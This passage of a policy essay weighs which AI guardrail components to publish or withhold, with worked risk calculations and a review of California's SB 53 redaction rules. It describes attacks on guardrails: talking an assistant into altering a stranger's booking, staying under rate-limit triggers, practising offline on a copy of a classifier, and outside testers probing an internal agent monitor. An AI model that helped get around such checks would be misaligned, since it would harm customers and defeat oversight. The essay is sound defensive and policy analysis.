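| Users can remove the safeguard | Mostly no | Editing a copy doesn't change the company's server. A check that runs on the user's own computer is an exception. |
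| Nobody can recall the release | In part | Copies of the file survive, but the company can change the live rule. |
| The developer can't monitor use | In part | Private practice leaves no log. Every message to the live service still does. |
| Defenders gain a capable tool | Mostly no | They can learn what the service will refuse, but can't make it accept. |
| Openness spreads power | Mostly no | The company still writes the rules and decides who gets access. |

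The case for outside scrutiny is stronger for a guardrail file than for weights in two respects. When users found the bad line in Grok's prompt in February 2025, xAI could correct the service for everyone at once, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. A list of rules is also ordinary text, so readers can notice a gap in it without training in machine learning.

Amodei's doubt about who benefits applies almost unchanged to guardrail files, since an honest reader and an attacker can find the same gap. His biology example applies less directly, because these files contain rules about dangerous subjects rather than knowledge of them. A rule against helping with pathogens is useful to an attacker only if the model knows the subject and the rule reveals how to get around it.

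In June 2026, Anthropic was able to disable two hosted models for every customer in the world. A company that can do that can also replace a blocking threshold, but it can't recall copies of the old file, as NHS England found when outsiders kept copies of its code.

The argument about monitoring also carries over only in part. Amodei worries that nobody can monitor what people do with an open model at any point. When a company publishes a guardrail, it can't see attackers practicing against it, but it can still see the attack itself.

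Hugging Face would have gained only a little from reading the hosted models' guardrail files. It might have learned before the attack that those models would refuse its logs, and prepared an alternative, but it could have learned the same thing by submitting some old logs as a test. During the attack, it needed a model that would process the logs. Reading the files would not have stopped the refusals unless Hugging Face had used them to get around the filter, as an attacker would.

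The argument about power is the easiest to overstate. Open weights let a customer leave a provider and keep using the model. A public guardrail file gives customers better grounds for complaint and gives smaller companies something to copy when they write their own rules. But reading all of Fable's guardrails would not have kept a customer from losing access to Fable in June.

The marginal risk of publishing a guardrail file is also measured against a different baseline, which is what an attacker can already learn through the chat window. In the earlier example of the travel company, publishing the rules lets through five more of every 100 forbidden requests. Another company's release hardly changes that figure, because an allowed list for hotel bookings contains no information about a bank's assistant. Better probing methods could shrink it. OpenAI concluded from its own incident that advanced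 models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. If such models become equally good at working out guardrail rules from the outside, publishing the rules will add less risk, because hiding them will offer less protection. Nobody has tested this on a guardrail like Uber's.

Progress in open models also gives attackers less reason to bypass some guardrails. Someone who wants a working exploit can run an altered copy of GLM-5.3, if they can afford the machines, instead of spending a week trying to bypass a hosted model's filter. The filter matters most when the hosted model can do something that no downloadable model can, and that lead may last only months. The travel assistant's guardrails remain useful however good open models become, because they protect customers' bookings.

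## Which parts can be published, and which must be kept back?

The travel company can decide file by file what to publish from its repository. For each file, it can ask whether the protection the file provides depends on secrecy, how quickly the company could replace the file, whether an outsider could work out its contents anyway, and who could improve it by reading it.

| Item | Does protection depend on ignorance? | Quick to replace? | Can outsiders infer it? | Who could improve it? | Verdict |
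|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | It shouldn't | Yes | Largely | Customers, journalists, researchers | Publish, without tool details |
| Allowed list | Partly | The wording, but not the subjects | The subjects, but not the wording | Customers and specialists | Publish a summary |
| Threshold | Partly | Yes | With a matching classifier | Almost nobody | Keep back; publish error rates |
| Classifier weights | Partly | No | Not easily | A few researchers | Keep back if the company trained them |
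| Test prompts | Partly | Slowly | Some of them | Researchers, customers | Publish a sample |
| Permission code | No | Yes | Partly | Any competent programmer | Publish after a review |
| Credentials | Entirely | Yes | No | Nobody | Never publish |

### Reasons for the verdicts

Credentials meet the condition for a legitimate secret, but they shouldn't be in any repository, even a private one.

Permission code is the best candidate for publication because reading it doesn't help a stranger move a booking, and an outside programmer may notice a case it misses. But serious flaws can stay in public code for a long time, as they did in the British codebases, so the company should publish only once it has reviewed the code and has someone ready to fix what readers report.

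OWASP says developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. Publishing the prompt also lets customers object to a bad instruction, as Grok's users did. A company can still leave out the tool descriptions, which would interest an attacker much more than a customer.

The allowed list is the hardest case because its exact wording helped Uber's attackers most, but customers have a good reason to know what the assistant will help with. The company could publish a plain summary, such as "flights, hotels and changes to your own bookings", and keep back the exact wording given to the classifier. There is little evidence for this compromise. If a test showed that attackers do as well with the summary as with the full list, there would be little reason to hide the wording.

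The company should publish the share of forbidden messages that get through at its chosen threshold and the share of legitimate messages that the guardrail blocks. Outsiders need these figures to understand what the threshold does. Few readers could judge the threshold from its value alone, because whether 0.7 is better than 0.8 depends on the classifier and the messages it receives. A customer could use the figures to complain that the guardrail is too strict, but an attacker would learn little from them about which messages would pass.

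If the company uses a classifier that anyone can download, the weights are already public, and it can hide only the fact that it uses them. A classifier that the company trained itself is worth keeping back, because attackers with a copy could practice on it privately without limit, and a replacement would take time to train. Meta released Llama Guard for other companies to build on, but the travel company would gain no comparable benefit from releasing its own classifier.

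Publishing some test prompts would let outsiders notice, for example, that nobody had tested requests in Portuguese or requests from someone claiming to be a passenger's husband. Publishing all of them would show attackers the same gaps and tempt the company's developers to improve the score on the public prompts without improving the guardrail. The company should therefore publish a sample with the results and keep a separate set private. It should hold back any prompt that still gets past the guardrail until it has fixed the weakness.

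### Limiting attempts

Secrecy is only one way to make attacks fail. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each attempt on the assistant succeeds 15 percent of the time if the attacker knows the allowed list and 10 percent if she doesn't (both rates are invented). If the attempts are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives her chance of at least one success.

| Number of attempts | List known | List hidden |
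|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 39% | 27% |
| 20 | 96% | 88% |

Over 20 attempts, hiding the list reduces her chance from 96 to 88 percent. If the company leaves the list public but closes her account after three attempts, her chance falls to 39 percent. Limiting attempts therefore helps much more than secrecy here, although using both lowers her chance further, to 27 percent.

The limit loses most of its value if she can open new accounts. With three attempts per account, she succeeds on 39 percent of accounts when she knows the list, so she needs about 2.6 accounts on average. When the list is hidden, she needs about 3.7. If opening an account takes only an email address, hiding the list means she needs roughly one more address.

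Practising offline can defeat the limit. Suppose the company publishes the list and uses a downloadable classifier, and practice on a private copy raises her success rate on the live service to 60 percent per attempt. Three attempts then give her a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Withholding whatever makes her copy match the live system could then matter more than limiting her messages. This is another reason to keep back the exact wording and the threshold even when the classifier is public.

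Assuming that attempts are independent also makes the limit look more effective than it is. An average success rate of 15 percent could mean that 15 percent of attackers have a wording that always works and the rest have none that works. Closing accounts after three attempts would then achieve nothing, because the successful attackers need only one.

A strict limit can also hurt honest customers. The company can't observe intent directly, so it would have to count blocked messages, some of which are legitimate. In Uber's tests, Pal and colleagues found that the guardrail wrongly blocked 3.6 percent of legitimate messages on average, but only 0.8 percent for the travel assistant. If errors are independent, a customer who sends 50 ordinary messages has about a 27 percent chance of being blocked at least three times at the higher rate, and just under 1 percent at the lower one. The risk is higher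 for someone whose usual phrasing the classifier repeatedly misclassifies. Three blocks should probably lead to a pause or a human review before the company closes an account, with faster closure for plainly malicious attempts.

### A forbidden booking change

Suppose Dana, a customer, wants to reschedule a stranger's Lisbon flight. She has read the published permission code, and she tells the assistant a convincing story about being the passenger's travel agent. The input classifier allows the message because changing flights is part of the assistant's job. The model treats her story as true and calls the booking tool with the stranger's booking number and a new date.

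The tool's code takes Dana's customer number from her login session and compares it with the booking owner's. The numbers don't match, so the tool returns an error and leaves the booking unchanged, even though Dana has fooled both the classifier and the model.

This works only if the customer number comes from the login session. If the model supplies it, Dana can talk the model into supplying the stranger's number. The check also has to cover every route to a booking, including any older tool the developers have forgotten.

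Developers sometimes leave written rules unenforced in their software. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses the airline part of τ²-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service assistants, in which the written policy includes two warnings that the booking software doesn't check its own cancellation rules. The researchers added a gate in ordinary code that checked each change the model requested against the rules and the current database before carrying it out. If the request broke a rule, the gate returned an error message to the model.

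That gate did not apply to requests to read information. A similar gate at the travel company would stop Dana from moving the stranger's flight but not from finding out when the stranger was leaving. To protect itineraries, the company would also have to check that an itinerary belongs to the user before showing it.

### Giving the assistant less power

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a strict version in which the assistant could read the customer's own records and public data but could not change anything. With those permissions, Dana couldn't move anyone's flight, even if she persuaded the model to try. Honest customers couldn't move their own flights through the assistant either, so the travel company would need somewhat looser permissions, such as letting the assistant change only the logged-in customer's bookings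 during that session.

Such rules may take less work to write than one might expect. The same paper turned the enforceable parts of benchmark policies for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company into 45 rules covering 43 tools. An AI system drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. They came to 583 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program. An outside expert could read that much in an afternoon, which strengthens the case for publishing the rules.

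Rules in code can still be wrong, and two of the 45 were stricter than the policy they came from. *NOMOS* (2026), which also converts written policies into checks on tool calls, replayed its rules against recorded conversations to see what they would have blocked. One airline rule, which required the customer's confirmation before a booking, would have blocked five of the six booking calls in conversations where the unguarded assistant completed its task. Six calls is a tiny sample, but a company would want to know this before switching the rule on. The automatic warning didn't catch the problem because it was set to go off only when a rule blocked at least 90 percent of such calls.

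Checks in code needn't make an assistant much less useful. In customer-service tests, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that when an assistant broke a rule, enforcement improved compliance without reducing its success at the task. The assistant gets an error and can then try a permitted route.

### Where a permission check stops helping

Permission code can't stop harmful text. If Dana persuades the assistant to write a convincing scam email or instructions for making a weapon, the model doesn't need to call the booking tool. The code can check a database to see who owns a booking, but no database records whether a paragraph is dangerous. The company still needs a classifier or refusal training for harmful text, and an attacker may learn something useful from reading about either.

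Even some rules about actions depend on the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) examined 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy and found that 29 of them (67 percent) can't be verified from the contents of the tool call alone, because they also require the conversation or an earlier lookup. A gate written in ordinary code should be able to check some of those 29 if it can query the database itself. But confirming that a customer agreed to a £200 change fee requires interpreting what she wrote, unless the company makes her press a button to accept it.

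The button is often the better design. The company can publish the fact that every paid change requires a button press, because nobody can trigger that press for her by typing in the chat window.

### Monitoring, identity checks and fast updates

A rate limit still works when its design is public, because an attacker who knows she gets three attempts still gets only three. But the details can help her avoid it. If she reads that the company closes accounts after three blocked messages in a day, she can stop at two. That allows about 60 attempts a month, enough for near-certain success at either of the rates above. The company should count attempts over a longer period. It can disclose that it does this but keep the exact triggers private, for the same reason that public bodies hide their fraud-detection rules.

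Identity checks make the limit apply to people as well as accounts. They are easier for the travel company than for a general chatbot, because the company already knows the names and payment details of people who have booked with it. It could let anyone ask about hotels but require a verified account for changes. Some attackers will get through with stolen identities, and every check puts off some honest customers, so stricter checks make sense for riskier actions.

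Monitoring can catch what the other controls miss, though often too late to prevent it. If Dana finds a bug in the permission code and moves a stranger's flight, the company may be able to move it back, but it can't take back text she has already copied. Logs also create a privacy risk. Uber's routine records contain decisions and measurements instead of full messages, and Pal and colleagues say the company samples, redacts and later deletes any content it keeps for investigation.

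A company that can update its rules quickly can stop others from reusing an attack once monitoring detects it. A bad update can also break things quickly, which is a reason to keep a staged rollout like Uber's and the ability to restore the previous version.

These controls can work even when the public knows how the company operates, but only if the company runs the service. They therefore offer little help to a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model's weights.

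### The case for withholding more

The verdicts above assume that most failures are small and that the company can repair the damage. That assumption doesn't hold for a hosted model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incidents it covers include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

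For a failure on that scale, even a small benefit from secrecy may be worth having. Suppose 1,000 people try to get this help, and each has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of success when the guardrail's details are public and a 1 in 10,000 chance when they are hidden. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 14 percent with publication and 9.5 percent without it. A gap of that size might not justify hiding the details of a guardrail on booking changes from customers, but preventing a weapons disaster in about one case out of 23 would be a very good reason to keep the details back.

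The usual argument for openness is also weaker here, because fixing a flaw helps only with later attempts. If a malicious reader finds the flaw first and uses it to cause an epidemic, the company can't learn from the mistake in the ordinary way. The test prompts may be dangerous too, since a good test of a biology filter could contain information the filter is meant to block.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that AI companies use inside their own organisations. It argues that describing how a company trains a model to behave will generally not reveal specific weaknesses, but that describing particular monitors or classifiers could. It recommends publishing redacted or general accounts and sharing the sensitive details with trusted outsiders.

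For a model with catastrophic capabilities, the developer should probably withhold the classifier, its detailed rules and the full test set. But secrecy is a poor reason to release a model whose guardrail fails as soon as someone learns how it works. In the example, hiding the details still left a 9.5 percent chance of disaster. A developer who found that risk unacceptable would have to improve the guardrail, remove the capability or decide not to offer the model.

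### Letting some people look

Developers can withhold a file from the public and still share it with selected outside testers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found several kinds of weakness, including attacks that worked on many different requests, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

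In another case, David Rein of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. These examples show that honest experts can find flaws without the files being published. We can't tell from them what a larger public group would have found, or how much sooner.

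Private access also lets the company choose sympathetic testers, limit what they see or bar them from publishing. Charnock and colleagues say that confidentiality can make companies more willing to accept scrutiny. That is probably true, but confidentiality can also keep customers from learning that a company ignored a serious warning. Agreements should therefore let testers say publicly what access they had, whether they found serious problems and whether the company fixed them, even if they have to keep the technical details private.

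A bug bounty pays people to report flaws, so many more people look for them. The travel company could invite the public to attack a test copy of its assistant filled with invented bookings, which would protect customers and make it easier to promise not to sue. It should pay for each kind of weakness, because paying for every wording that gets past the classifier would bring in thousands of near-duplicates.

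In coordinated disclosure, as Hall and colleagues describe it, someone who finds a flaw first tells the owner privately, then publishes after a delay that allows time for a fix. Full disclosure gives everyone the details at once, including people who want to use them. Coordinated disclosure suits a mistake in the permission code well, because the company can correct the only copy that matters. If a family of messages gets past a classifier, the fix may be only partial, so the finder might publish the general weakness and leave out the working examples.

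Delaying publication of a flaw protects fewer people when the model is open-weight, because old copies keep the flaw. The delay gives companies that run the model time to switch to a corrected version or add other protections, but it doesn't help against people who want the unsafe version.

A company can also delay publishing the guardrail files themselves. An old test set becomes fairly safe to publish once the company has fixed the failures it revealed and written new tests. An old allowed list is riskier to publish because it would still be a good guide to the current one.

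### What the law lets companies redact

SB 53 puts a version of this compromise into law. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties are for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law wouldn't cover a travel company that rents someone else's model.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and responds to serious incidents. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These provisions do not require it to publish a system prompt, a list of blocked requests or a classifier. The law's "thresholds" are levels of dangerous capability, not the scores at which a filter blocks a message.

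The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It also has to keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the public version. But the redaction clause doesn't require the developer to send the original to anyone, so a reader has to take the stated reason largely on trust.

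Trade secrets are the most questionable of these grounds. Hiding a classifier's weak point may protect the public, but hiding a cheap method of testing may protect only the company's profits or reputation. The law allows companies to hide either, but requires them to justify it.

Some information goes to the state instead of the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. It also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

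Companies had written similar exceptions into their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an OpenAI commitment to publish information about safeguards for models above its "High" risk level, redacted or summarized where necessary to protect intellectual property or safety. SB 53 also requires developers to explain redactions and penalizes them for misleading the public.

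Even when a safety framework is published, readers may not be able to track how it changes. *Silent Revision* (2026) collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, along with each company's account of its changes. It concluded that the public record makes revisions hard to follow, and that the gaps in it aren't random. A guardrail file would have the same problem if a company replaced it without showing what had changed. An ordinary public repository would avoid this, provided the company uses it for the live version.

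The law took effect on 1 January 2026 despite President Trump's order three weeks earlier discouraging state regulation of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). It was still in force in mid-November, but a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), so that may change. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains.

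California is still deciding how to apply its law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how much detail a framework should contain among the open questions. It describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check them. For now, the companies' role is further along than the public checks. One new California law creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and another will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but Moses points out that neither forces a developer to accept an audit.

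In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors who work inside AI companies. On 18 November, California published broad recommendations for new legislation. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, describes them as covering safety standards, continuing oversight and emergency powers. The recommendations aren't law, but if the state does require independent verification, someone outside the company could check whether a redaction protects the public, which readers can't tell from a blacked-out page.

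The travel company could voluntarily adopt the useful parts of SB 53. It could publish its configuration with the sensitive lines removed, give a short reason for each removal, keep the originals, and let an independent tester compare the two versions. A customer would then know that the company had a rule about itineraries and that someone had tested it, even if she couldn't read the sentence the classifier uses.
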